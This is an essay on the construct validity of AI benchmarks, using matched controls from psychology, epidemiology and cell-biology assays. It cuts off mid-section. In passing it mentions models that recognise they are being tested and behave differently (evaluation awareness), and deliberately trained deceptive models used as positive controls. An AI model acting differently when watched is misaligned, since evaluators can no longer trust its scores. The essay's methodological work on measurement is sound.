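# Do AI benchmark and safety scores measure what they name? Confounds, matched controls and the attribution of evaluation results

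## What it takes to attribute a score to a capability

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence use benchmarks to compare models, especially large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. These models can answer questions, write programs or operate other software. Most benchmarks are named after a property, such as mathematical reasoning or honesty, but the score is only the share of tasks that a model passed. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers mostly report the two as if they were the same. This is justified only if nothing other than the named property could have produced the score. Psychologists and medical researchers have worked on this problem for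 decades, and much of their work also applies to AI benchmarks.

### One score and its possible causes

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents, meaning language models with access to software tools, passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks by doing nothing. This can happen when the scoring rule only compares the final booking records with the correct ones, and some customers ask for changes that the airline should refuse. An agent that leaves those records alone passes, whatever its reason. A score of 38% on such a test therefore does not by itself show that an agent can handle more than a third of booking requests.

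An agent that does act may reach the same score because it can handle bookings, or because it met the tasks or their answers in its training data (test-set contamination) and repeats them from memory. It may also have practised the test's format, such as the answer layout the scorer expects. Part of the score may come from the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory management. In such tests the harness often includes a second language model that plays the customer, and Caban reports an experiment in which swapping one simulated customer for another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

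The model's general traits could also explain the score. The model may be good at most things, so the score may reflect general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated benchmarks, rather than any skill specific to bookings. It may be cautious, declining whatever looks doubtful and gaining points on every task where declining is right. Or it may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with a real customer, whether or not its output mentions the test.

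The target cause is the property or mechanism that people claim a score reflects, which here is skill with bookings. A non-specific effect is a change in the score that many different causes can produce. A confound is another cause that varies with the target cause and also affects the score. For example, newer models may reason better than older ones and may also have seen more of the old test questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the scores of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with those of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The later models scored markedly higher even though their questions were harder. Nobody can tell from the totals alone whether the models improved, the test had become too easy to separate them, or its questions had leaked into the training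 data.

### Ways of changing the model

Many studies look for the cause of a score by changing the model instead of the test. One way is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as ten thousand solved algebra problems. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The model picks up the examples' tone, length and layout along with the algebra, and any of these can change its score.

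In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a problem, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from an answer key, people's ratings or another model. This method doesn't require example solutions for the model to copy.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without any training, by adding a steering vector to its activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes for each word or piece of a word. The experimenter replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets its strength. A common way to obtain *v* is to average the activations on texts that show some feature, such as honesty, and subtract the average on texts that lack it. If the two sets of texts also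 differ in length or politeness, *v* will include that difference too. A large enough *α* will also disturb the output for almost any *v*.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met the attribution problem early because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. The problem does not matter for some purposes. An employer who doesn't care how well workers handle wooden blocks can still use a block test if the scores predict something he does care about, which is called the criterion. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with tests that have no adequate criterion. They called the attribute that such a test supposedly reflects a construct, and wanted to know which constructs account for the differences in people's scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers or users claim it measures.

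Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but rival explanations matter once someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic aspiration, since an ambitious student would also sweat at a failed exam. Cronbach and Meehl then add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. Ambition has no obvious link to electric shocks, and it should correlate with vocational aim. The near-zero correlations are as important as the high ones because they make the aspiration explanation hard to defend.

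Using a benchmark score to forecast results on more tasks from the same source requires little theory. But people who decide whether to deploy a model usually want a forecast for situations unlike the test, so they have to rely on the construct, the capability the score is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl made the same argument about counsellors who have to predict how a client will behave in new circumstances.

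*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for checking two kinds of validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same property. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not merely repeat what tests of other properties measure. An investigator measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Measurements of the same property by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different properties by different methods. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different properties by the same method, which is much harder to achieve.

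In much of the published data that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, the results depended more on the method of measurement than on the property being measured. In one set of experiments on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as strongly as repeated wheel readings of the same drive. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. Scores on two AI tests of different skills may likewise correlate because the tests share a harness, with the same prompts, tools and scorer.

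A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with tests of something else. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test was the classic example. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was distinct. Kearns describes a similar failure among language models. When researchers use psychologists' statistical methods to extract underlying capabilities from a large table of benchmark scores, the results are often proxies for model size. A safety benchmark that large models pass and small models fail may also be measuring size. Reviewers have since assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks.

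Campbell and Fiske noted that whether something counts as method or property depends on the tester's purpose. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts the results of one questionnaire but is the object of study in another. Likewise, caution interferes with a test of booking skill but may be part of what the tester wants to measure in a test of harmlessness.

### Negative, positive and matched controls

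A pattern of correlations can make a rival explanation unlikely, but an experimenter usually needs a comparison condition to exclude it. One kind is a negative control, a condition or measurement in which the target cause cannot act, so any effect seen there must come from something else. For example, the do-nothing agent has no skill with bookings, so its 38% must come from the tasks and the way the benchmark scores them.

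Laboratory scientists routinely run negative controls. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the term in epidemiology, where researchers often can only observe who took a drug and who fell ill. They can rerun the analysis with an illness that the drug cannot affect, or with a drug that cannot affect the illness. An association in the rerun suggests bias. A valid negative control must have no causal link to the variable it tests and must be open to the same biases as the comparison of interest (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, *Negative controls and how to use them*, 2026).

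A control exposes only the biases it shares with the system being tested, which is easy to overlook. The do-nothing agent is scored by the same rule as a working agent, so it exposes faults in that rule. But it has no training data to remember, so even if it had scored zero, the working agent's result could still have come from memorised answers. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result, which is about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, not zero. A later paper, also titled *Negative controls*, warns that even a clean null does not prove the absence of bias, because two biases in opposite directions can cancel each other.

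A positive control is a case where researchers already know the effect exists. *Method Validity*, a chapter by OHDSI, a network of researchers who work with health records, treats both positive and negative controls as questions with known answers. If no natural positive control is available, an analyst can create one, for instance by doubling the number of cases of an illness in the data and checking that the method finds a doubled risk. Similarly, if a search for deception in a language model finds nothing, the result means little until the same search has detected deception in a model that developers trained to deceive.

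A matched control is a comparison condition, such as a placebo pill, meant to share every feature of the treatment except the target cause. Maddocks, Kerry and colleagues (2016), in *Problematic placebos in physical therapy trials*, adopt a definition by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who divided a treatment's features into two kinds. Characteristic features are those that produce the effect according to the theory behind the treatment, and the rest are incidental. An adequate placebo has all the incidental features, none of the characteristic ones, and nothing more. A placebo for Prozac is simple to make, because it is the same tablet without fluoxetine. Exercise is harder, and Maddocks and colleagues wonder how anyone could design something that a patient believes is exercise but isn't. Training a language model is more like exercise than like a pill, because it combines content, format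 and practice.

### A gain of 30 points, of which 9 remain

Suppose a model scores 40 on a mathematics benchmark, then 70 after reinforcement learning in which a program rewards answers that match a key. The developers credit the 30-point gain to the correct feedback. Another team repeats the training with the same starting model, problems, number of steps and harness, but gives rewards regardless of whether answers are correct. This placebo version reaches 61. So 21 of the 30 points did not require correct feedback, and the remaining 9 (70 − 61) are attributable to it.

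The subtraction holds only if the placebo reproduces every non-specific effect of the real training, contains none of the target cause, and the effects add. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* sets out closely related assumptions for drug trials. A little algebra shows what happens when they fail. Let *S* be the effect of the target cause acting alone, *N* the sum of the non-specific effects, and *I* the amount by which the joint effect differs from *S* + *N*. The real training then yields 40 + *S* + *N* + *I*. If the placebo misses an amount *m* of the non-specific effects and contains an amount *c* of something it should not, it yields 40 + *N* − *m* + *c*. The difference between the two scores is

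*S* + *I* + *m* − *c*,

which equals *S* only when the other terms are zero or happen to cancel.

An incomplete placebo makes the target cause look too strong. If the real training teaches the model to put its final answer where the scorer looks for it, the random rewards do not, and the habit is worth 5 points, then *m* is 5 and the true effect is 4. Maddocks and colleagues suspect this kind of error in a trial that compared exercises for low back pain with switched-off electrotherapy devices. The trial found a large benefit, but the two groups of patients had very different experiences. Drug trials can have the same problem when patients can tell from side effects that they are not on the placebo. Some trials therefore use an active placebo, which imitates the side effects. *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomised trials* (Laursen, Nejstgaard and colleagues,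 2023) examined trials that used both active and ordinary placebos. Its main comparison was inconclusive, though two sensitivity analyses gave a larger and statistically significant difference.

If some of the target cause gets into the placebo, the estimate comes out too low. For example, if the second team's software discards garbled answers before drawing the random rewards, and those answers are mostly wrong, the placebo will reward correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. If this leak is worth 6 points, the true effect is 15, but subtraction still gives 9. In one trial of neck manipulation, the placebo left out the thrust but kept the therapist's touch and the movement of the neck, and the trial found no difference in pain. Maddocks and colleagues object that touch and movement themselves relieve neck pain. An extra ingredient in the placebo that helps also lowers the estimate.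 If random rewards instead damage the model, *c* is negative and the real training looks better than it is.

Even with a perfect placebo, the effects of the placebo and the target cause may not add, and on a test with a maximum score there is reason to expect they won't. Before training, the model fails 60 questions in 100. The placebo fixes 21 of these, or 35%. Assume that the target cause fixes a fraction *f* of the failures, regardless of which ones the placebo fixes. Together they leave 60 × 0.65 × (1 − *f*) failures. The real training left 30, so *f* is about 0.23, and the target cause alone would have fixed about 14 questions. Subtracting the placebo's 21 fixes from the real training's 30 attributes only 9 to the target cause, because it counts the roughly 5 questions that either cause would have fixed as the placebo's.

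Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested additivity by injecting salt solution into the jaw muscles of 48 volunteers, four times each, with or without the painkiller lidocaine and with or without the announcement of a painkiller. The pain reductions from hidden lidocaine and an openly given placebo summed to 6,279 on the study's scale, while openly given lidocaine reduced pain by 5,455. On those averages, the subtraction used in an ordinary trial would put the drug's effect at about 3,830, but the hidden drug reduced pain by about 4,650. The shortfall only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049), but it was larger in people with a strong placebo response. Effects can also reinforce each other. If better reasoning raises the score only once the model has learned the answer format, *I* is positive and the subtraction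 overstates the target cause's effect. *How Do They Add Up?*, a systematic review of 30 studies with the same kind of design, found evidence of additivity in 4 and of interaction in 16, and rated the overall risk of bias as high.

Lund and colleagues could measure the interaction because they could give the drug without the expectation. The equivalent in training would be correct feedback without practice in answering, which nobody can arrange. If the placebo is sound, the 9 points therefore measure what correct feedback adds on top of practice, which is often what a developer wants to know, but not what it would achieve alone.

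Chance can also produce a gap between scores. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between 70 and 61 is about 6.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so a gap of 9 could well be luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 2.1. Scores also vary from one training run to another, and accounting for that requires repeated runs rather than more questions. Both versions also need the same harness, since Caban reports a shift at least as large as 9 points from changing the simulated customer.

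## Laboratory assays: false signals and the controls that exposed them

Cell biologists can seldom watch the process they want to study, so they engineer cells to make something easy to measure when it occurs. This kind of test is called a reporter assay. To detect activity in one signalling pathway, they insert the gene for an enzyme the cells don't normally make behind a stretch of DNA that the pathway switches on. The enzyme is often luciferase, which fireflies use to produce light. A chemical that activates the pathway then causes the cells to make luciferase. After a day or so, the experimenter breaks the cells open, adds the fuel that luciferase needs and measures the light. If treated cells give more light than untreated ones, the experimenter infers that the chemical activated the pathway.

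But the light comes at the end of a chain of events. The pathway has to respond, the cell has to copy the gene and build the enzyme, and the enzyme has to last until the measurement. A chemical can interfere at any of these steps, and the light reading doesn't show which one. A benchmark score also comes at the end of a chain, which includes the harness and the scoring rule. Biologists have had longer to look for false signals, and some of the errors they found had gone undetected despite controls that seemed adequate.

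### Signals from dying cells

ToxCast, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme, tests chemicals in bulk with assays for many different proteins and processes. A database release described in *The ToxCast pipeline* (Feshuk, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, 2023) covered 9,541 substances. Toxicologists can use ToxCast data to compare one chemical's effects across hundreds of assays. *Analysis of the Effects of Cell Stress and Cytotoxicity* (Judson, Houck and colleagues, 2016) did this for 1,060 chemicals, including drugs, pesticides and consumer products, using 815 assay readouts. It aimed to distinguish the disruption of specific molecules from general stress and cell death.

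As the dose of a chemical approaches the level that kills cells, large numbers of assays begin to respond, a pattern toxicologists call the cytotoxicity burst. A cell close to death activates many signalling pathways, so it can switch on a reporter for a hormone receptor even if the chemical never binds to that receptor. The result looks like an ordinary positive unless researchers also run unrelated assays and see that the response isn't specific to hormones. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the hormone assay lacks discriminant validity at that dose.

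EPA researchers treat assay activity at concentrations toxic to cells as a false positive, so they look for the concentration at which each chemical's burst of such activity begins. *Mapping Mechanistic Pathways of Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Using Chemical Structure* applied the resulting rule to about 4,000 chemicals. The rule compares a chemical's AC50, the concentration that produces half its maximal response in an assay, with a lower bound on the concentrations at which the chemical is toxic to cells. The chemical counts as active in that assay if its AC50 is below the bound and inactive if it is above, however strong the signal.

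According to the National Toxicology Program (2024), many chemicals in these screens lack toxicity data that directly match the assay in question, and the burst analysis instead combines 91 toxicity assays into one limit per chemical. But a chemical may kill some types of cell at lower doses than others, or more slowly, so a signal below that limit can still come from dying cells if the cells in the assay are unusually sensitive.

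It is better to measure toxicity in the same wells as the signal. Ay-Albrecht, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data*, had such measurements for an assay of chemicals that block thyroid hormone receptors. A positive result in a blocking assay is a loss of light. Dying cells also give less light, so a toxic chemical can look like a receptor blocker. They compared each chemical's activity curve with its toxicity curve and relabelled the chemical as inactive unless its activity began at a clearly lower concentration than its toxicity. They also rejected signals that appeared only at the highest dose. Their final data set kept 48 positives from the thyroid screens, 12 for activation and 36 for blocking, alongside 6,049 inactive chemicals.

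The drawback of this strictness is that a rejected chemical may well act on the receptor at doses that kill the cells, and this assay could never detect it. The longer label that Ay-Albrecht and colleagues give these chemicals, "not active up to the cytotoxicity limit", is therefore more accurate than "inactive".

### The specificity ratio

A yes-or-no rule discards information about how far the active dose lies below the toxic one. The specificity ratio keeps it. In the form used in *Beyond Estrogenicity*, a study of the plastics chemical bisphenol A and its substitutes, the ratio is

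SR = IC10 / EC10.

IC10 is the concentration that reduces cell viability by 10%, and EC10 is the concentration that produces 10% of the maximum effect. For some reporters, toxicologists replace EC10 with the concentration at which the signal reaches 1.5 times that of untreated cells. If a chemical activates a reporter at 2 micromolar and reduces viability by 10% at 60 micromolar, dividing the second concentration by the first gives a ratio of 30.

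*Neurotoxic Effects of Mixtures of Perfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* measured how far nerve cells extend their fibres. A chemical that kills the cell also kills its fibres, so shortened fibres at a lethal dose are weak evidence of a specific effect. The study treats an effect as highly specific if the ratio is above 10. Between 1 and 10, the effect is valid but only moderately specific, and general toxicity could be causing it indirectly. Below 1, general toxicity is the likely cause.

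Some chemicals kill no cells at any dose tested, so their IC10 can't be measured. Toxicologists then substitute a prediction based on baseline toxicity, the minimum toxicity that any chemical has because its molecules lodge in cell membranes and destabilise them. *Effects of Chemicals in Reporter Gene Bioassays with Different Metabolic Activities* (Huchthausen, Braasch and colleagues, 2024) estimates that viability drops by 10% when membrane lipid holds about 26 millimoles of a chemical per litre, more or less regardless of the chemical. The dose needed to reach this concentration depends mainly on how readily the chemical moves from water into membranes and how much of it sticks to proteins and fats in the culture medium.

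Baseline toxicity also provides a check on the toxicity measurement. Huchthausen and colleagues divided the predicted IC10 by the measured one for 94 chemicals in three cell lines. Up to 28 chemicals were more than ten times as toxic as predicted, which suggests that they harm cells in some specific way. Seven were less than a tenth as toxic as predicted. Since no chemical should be less toxic than the baseline, Huchthausen and colleagues suspect wrong data on the chemicals' properties or an experimental fault, such as a chemical evaporating, breaking down or settling out of the solution.

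The same study used a reporter for oxidative stress, the damage that reactive forms of oxygen do to cells. In a breast cancer cell line, 31 of the 94 chemicals switched on the reporter. Huchthausen and colleagues had counted only activation at concentrations below IC10, so all 31 had already passed a simple version of the dose rule. Only five had a ratio above 10: cadmium chloride, genistein, o-aminophenol, a hair dye and an imidazole compound. The insecticide thiamethoxam showed no measurable toxicity in these cells, but it would join the five based on its predicted baseline toxicity.

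In a second cell line, from a liver cancer, 17 chemicals activated an oxidative-stress reporter and seven had a ratio above 10. Only o-aminophenol and the imidazole compound had ratios above 10 in both lines based on measured toxicity. Another 17 chemicals with ratios between 1 and 10 in the breast cells did not activate the reporter in the liver cells below the toxic dose. Huchthausen and colleagues think the liver assay is less sensitive, so the breast-cell results may not be false positives. On average, the liver assay required 1.75 times as much of a reference activator to give a signal, and its readings varied more between plates.

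A low ratio can also come from a real effect. The third cell line had a reporter for the glucocorticoid receptor, and only dexamethasone, a drug known to act on that receptor, activated it. Dexamethasone was active at about 0.36 nanomolar, but its specificity ratio was only 10.21. The other two cell lines showed no toxicity at more than 130,000 times the dose that was toxic in this one, so Huchthausen and colleagues infer that the drug harmed these cells through the receptor. When a chemical kills cells through the receptor being measured, its toxic dose stays close to its active dose, so the ratio is low.

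Oxidative stress raises the same difficulty. Lungu-Mitea and Lundqvist (2020) note in *Potentials and pitfalls of transient in vitro reporter bioassays* that a small increase in reactive oxygen can turn a normal signal into damage and then cell death, so they argue against judging oxidative stress by the same standard as effects on receptors. Some of the 26 chemicals that activated the breast-cell reporter without a measured ratio above 10 may really cause oxidative stress.

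The ratio also depends on how the experimenter measures toxicity. Huchthausen and colleagues mostly measured it by the area of the well that the cells covered, but in two of the cell lines they added a fluorescent test of cell health. The two methods agreed for most chemicals, but for the pesticide trichlorfon they gave toxic doses that differed by a factor of 716 in one line. Some imidazoles also appeared to make cells healthier as the dose rose.

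An experimenter can similarly compare the strength at which a steering vector changes the behaviour of interest with the strength at which it disrupts ordinary output. If the two strengths are close, the change in behaviour may be no more specific than a reporter signal from a dying cell. The dexamethasone result is a reason not to treat that closeness as conclusive.

### When the normalising signal falls

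Two wells on the same plate rarely hold the same number of cells, and the cells rarely take up the same amount of added DNA. Many laboratories correct for this with a second reporter. They add the gene for Renilla luciferase, an enzyme from a sea pansy, behind a stretch of DNA that should always be switched on, then divide the firefly signal by the Renilla signal. A well with twice as many working cells gives twice as much of both signals, so the ratio stays the same. This correction works only if the treatment doesn't change the Renilla signal.

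Lungu-Mitea and Lundqvist tested that assumption in zebrafish cells with an oxidative-stress reporter. They paired the same firefly reporter with eight different Renilla plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry the gene), then exposed the cells to the herbicide metazachlor. The normalised signal rose 107-fold with one plasmid and 14-fold with another in the same cell line.

They found the explanation by plotting the two signals separately. The firefly signal followed a similar pattern with either plasmid, and its largest increases in these cells were about 10- to 15-fold. The Renilla signal held steady with the second plasmid, but with the first it fell as the dose rose. A 15-fold rise in the firefly signal could produce a 107-fold rise in the ratio only if the Renilla signal dropped to about a seventh of its starting value, so most of the apparent effect came from the fall in Renilla, the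 ratio's denominator.

Lungu-Mitea and Lundqvist suspect that toxicity caused the drop. Laboratories usually test toxicity on cells without added DNA because this is cheaper and easier, but metazachlor harmed cells with added DNA at lower doses on four of the study's five measures of cell health. In some cases the Renilla signal fell more steeply than even the most sensitive of those measures. The signal may respond to stress before the other measures do, or something besides toxicity may have lowered it. For instance, plasmids compete for the cell's limited machinery for reading genes. The Renilla plasmid that held steady next to the firefly reporter also lost signal as the dose rose when it was alone in the cell, which toxicity by itself does not explain.

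Developers take the same risk when they report a model's score relative to a baseline model or condition. The ratio can improve because the baseline got worse, so readers need both raw scores.

### A drug that acted on the reporter

Cells build proteins by reading a gene in groups of three letters, and certain groups mean "stop". A nonsense mutation puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so the cell produces a shortened protein or none. Such mutations can cause cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, among other diseases. A drug that made cells read through the false stop could in principle treat many of these diseases. *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations* (Welch et al., 2007) presented a candidate, PTC124, later named ataluren.

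The search for the drug had used a firefly luciferase gene with a false stop in it. Cells with this gene should give off more light only if they read through the stop and produce the whole enzyme. PTC124 increased the light without increasing the amount of messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, so it was evidently not making the cells copy the gene more often. Nobody had checked whether the drug made the finished enzyme last longer.

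Auld, Thorne and colleagues (2009), in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression*, had reason to suspect this. In an earlier survey of 70,000 samples, Auld's group had identified 71 luciferase inhibitors with the same core structure as PTC124. Inside a cell, a luciferase inhibitor can increase the light instead of reducing it. Cells normally break down half of their firefly luciferase in about four hours. Luciferase with an inhibitor attached resists this breakdown, so it accumulates over the day or more that the cells spend with the drug. The experimenter then adds a large excess of luciferase's fuel, which pushes the inhibitor off the enzyme, and the extra luciferase produces more light.

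PTC124 strongly inhibited purified luciferase, with half-maximal inhibition at 7 nanomolar. In cells with the false stop, it increased light output at similarly low doses, with a half-maximal effect at about 30 nanomolar. These results fit the stabilisation account, but also a drug that both binds luciferase and promotes read-through.

The more telling experiment was an orthogonal assay, which tests for the same cause using a different measurement. Auld and colleagues put a false stop into the gene for Renilla luciferase, which PTC124 does not inhibit, and kept the rest of the plasmid the same. If PTC124 made cells read through stops, it should have raised the Renilla light as well. It had no effect after 72 hours, while the firefly signal rose by about 1,300% over the same period. Two antibiotics known to cause read-through, G418 and gentamicin, did raise the Renilla light. These positive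 controls showed that the Renilla assay could detect read-through.

Auld and colleagues also deliberately produced the false signal with the other enzyme, Renilla luciferase. When they added a compound that inhibits this enzyme to the Renilla assay, the compound appeared to cause read-through. An orthogonal assay rules out an effect on the first instrument, but a different compound may disturb the orthogonal assay's own instrument.

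To test whether PTC124 really made firefly luciferase last longer, they mixed purified luciferase with trypsin, which digests proteins. Firefly luciferase lost half its activity in 8 minutes without PTC124 and in 17 minutes with it. For Renilla luciferase, the times were 4 and 5 minutes. *Molecular basis for the high-affinity binding and stabilization of firefly luciferase* (Auld, Lovell and colleagues, 2010) followed this up with crystal structures of the firefly enzyme.

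### Inactive analogues

Chemists often test a drug on cells alongside an inactive analogue, a molecule of nearly the same structure that does not act on the drug's target. If the analogue has no effect on the cells, the chemical properties it shares with the drug are unlikely to cause the drug's effect.

Auld and colleagues made ten analogues of PTC124, and their results show how this control can mislead. One analogue, 1k, barely raised the light in cells, and its weak inhibition of purified luciferase could alone explain why. A chemist who believed in read-through could have presented 1k as an excellent inactive analogue, since it shared the core structure and lacked the effect. But subtracting its signal from that of PTC124 would have credited the whole artefact to read-through, because 1k lacked the non-specific effect that a matched control has to reproduce.

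Auld and colleagues tested two luciferase inhibitors from an unrelated chemical family with no known connection to read-through, and these also increased the cells' light output. Across PTC124, its ten analogues and these two inhibitors, the dose needed to inhibit purified luciferase closely tracked the dose needed to increase light output in cells (*r*² = 0.85). The researchers could see this relationship because they tested a series of compounds of graded strength rather than a single analogue. Such a series can show which of two properties a signal follows, as long as the two do not rise and fall together across it.

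The artefact had probably also influenced the drug's development. Chemists had prepared thousands of variants of the original compound and selected those that gave the strongest apparent read-through in the firefly assay. Auld and colleagues think this selection made PTC124 about 20 times as potent against luciferase as the best related compounds in their survey. Repeated selection on a flawed measurement can thus increase the error in its results. The same concern applies when developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on one benchmark.

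These results left open whether ataluren (PTC124) works, and Auld and colleagues accepted that it might cause read-through as well as stabilise luciferase. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, then found no read-through activity in a range of reporter assays. *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor* tested a different gene, which encodes the receptor for leptin, a hormone involved in appetite. In cells with a false stop in that gene, the aminoglycoside G418 restored signalling to about 20% of normal, while PTC124 restored none at any dose.

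The case for ataluren rests largely on its effects on proteins other than luciferase. *Ataluren suppresses a premature termination codon in an MPS I-H mouse* lists several whose production or function the drug has restored, including dystrophin, which is missing in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the protein that is faulty in cystic fibrosis. These proteins do not resemble luciferase or one another, so the same accidental binding seems unlikely to explain all of the results. The study also cites a report that rejects the luciferase explanation under the conditions of the original screen, but it acknowledges that phase 3 trials in cystic fibrosis found no significant improvement in lung function. Either way, the firefly luciferase signal is poor evidence for read-through, so the argument has to depend on experiments that do not use it.

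*High-Throughput Screening to Predict Chemical-Assay Interference*, a survey of chemicals that interfere with common assays, used PTC124 as the positive control for luciferase inhibition.

### Endotoxin in a protein preparation

In the cases so far, the chemical that the experimenters added caused the signal, though by an unexpected route. With reagent contamination, the signal comes from something they did not know they were adding. Heat-shock proteins help other proteins keep their shape when a cell is under stress. Around 2000, several groups added one of these proteins, Hsp70, to immune cells and found that the cells released inflammatory molecules such as tumour necrosis factor. They reported that Hsp70 also alerts the immune system. But laboratories commonly produce human Hsp70 in bacteria whose outer wall contains endotoxin, and even minute amounts of endotoxin provoke the same response.

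Researchers knew that endotoxin could contaminate their protein preparations, and they used boiling as a control. Boiling destroys a protein's shape, while endotoxin is reputed to survive heat, so if boiling a preparation abolished its effect on immune cells, the protein seemed to be responsible. *Endotoxin contamination in recombinant human heat shock protein 70* (Gao and Tsan, 2003) compared a highly purified preparation of Hsp70 with a less pure one. The less pure preparation triggered the release of tumour necrosis factor and the highly purified one did not, although the protein in both appeared intact and functional. Endotoxin alone, at the level present in the less pure preparation, had about the same effect.

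Boiling was meant to inactivate the Hsp70 and leave the endotoxin active, but this control failed because small amounts of endotoxin also lose much of their activity when heated. The highly purified Hsp70 was a better control because it kept the protein and removed most of the endotoxin. A sample of the solution with endotoxin but no Hsp70 tests whether endotoxin alone can produce the effect.

Gao and Tsan's experiments undermine earlier studies that relied on boiling to rule out endotoxin. But Gao and Tsan tested only particular preparations and measured one inflammatory signal, so their results do not show that heat-shock proteins have no immune function.

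### Guides that cut nothing

CRISPR is a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA, the guide, leads an enzyme called Cas9 to a matching sequence, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a mistake that disables the gene. Cancer researchers use thousands of guides at once, one or a few per cell, and see which cells disappear from the dish over the following weeks. If cells with guides against a certain gene die out, the cancer seems to depend on that gene, which may then become a target for drugs.

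The usual negative control was a guide that matches nothing in the human genome. Cells with this guide are handled the same way and produce the same Cas9, but their DNA is not cut. Cells with a gene-targeting guide therefore differ from the controls in two ways, the loss of the gene and the cut itself. Cuts harm cells, which tend to stop dividing while they repair the damage.

For most genes this makes little difference, because a cell has only a few copies to cut. Cancer cells, however, often carry many copies of some stretches of their DNA, so one guide causes many cuts. Aguirre, Meyers and colleagues found that guides aimed at such stretches slowed cell growth even if they hit genes that the cells were not using, or DNA between genes (*Genomic copy number dictates a gene-independent cell response to CRISPR/Cas9 targeting*, 2016). They also found that, among guides that matched several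 places in the genome, those with more matches did more harm. In two cancer models, Munoz, Cassiani and colleagues found that every gene in a highly multiplied stretch appeared essential, including genes that were switched off (*CRISPR screens provide a comprehensive assessment of cancer vulnerabilities*, 2016).

A gene that the cell does not express makes a good negative control, because disabling it should not affect the cell. A control guide that cuts DNA the cell does not need is a better match for the real guide than one that cuts nothing. If the target gene is in a region that has been copied many times, the control guide should make about as many cuts as the real one.

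### Rescue experiments

A rescue experiment checks the same claim without relying on a second guide. After disabling a gene, the experimenter adds a working copy with small changes in its sequence, so that the guide no longer recognises it but the protein stays the same. If the cells recover, the loss of that gene harmed them. If they stay sick, the harm came from the cutting or from damage elsewhere in the genome. Adding the gene back can mislead when the cell makes far more of the protein than normal, so a careful experimenter also tests a broken copy, which should not help.

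If a drug kills cancer cells by blocking a certain protein, cells that survive the removal of that protein should no longer respond to the drug. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials*, used CRISPR to remove the supposed targets of several cancer drugs. The cancer cells grew well without these proteins, although earlier experiments with other methods had suggested that the cells needed them. The drugs also killed the altered cells about as effectively as the original ones, so their effects on the supposed targets were not what killed the cells.

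Lin and colleagues went on to look for the real target of one of the drugs, OTS964. Its developers had designed it to block a protein called PBK, but removing PBK had shown that this was not how it worked. Lin and colleagues exposed cancer cells to the drug until resistant ones emerged, and found that these carried mutations in the gene for another protein, CDK11. This was only a correlation, because resistant cells can pick up other mutations too. They then introduced a CDK11 mutation into cells that had never been exposed to the drug. Those cells also became resistant, which supported CDK11 as the real target.

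## Altered tests: new questions, missing inputs and impossible tasks

People who test language models can check whether a good score depends on a particular cause by keeping the model the same and changing the test to remove that cause. For example, they can ask newly written questions, whose answers the model cannot have memorised, or withhold the image that a question is about. Researchers used similar reasoning when cancer drugs kept killing cells that lacked the drugs' supposed targets, which showed that the drugs worked in some other way.

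### New questions of equal difficulty

A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers should do worse on new questions. It will also do worse if the new questions are harder, so the two sets must be equally difficult for the comparison to show memorisation. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of questions meant to match the difficulty of GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

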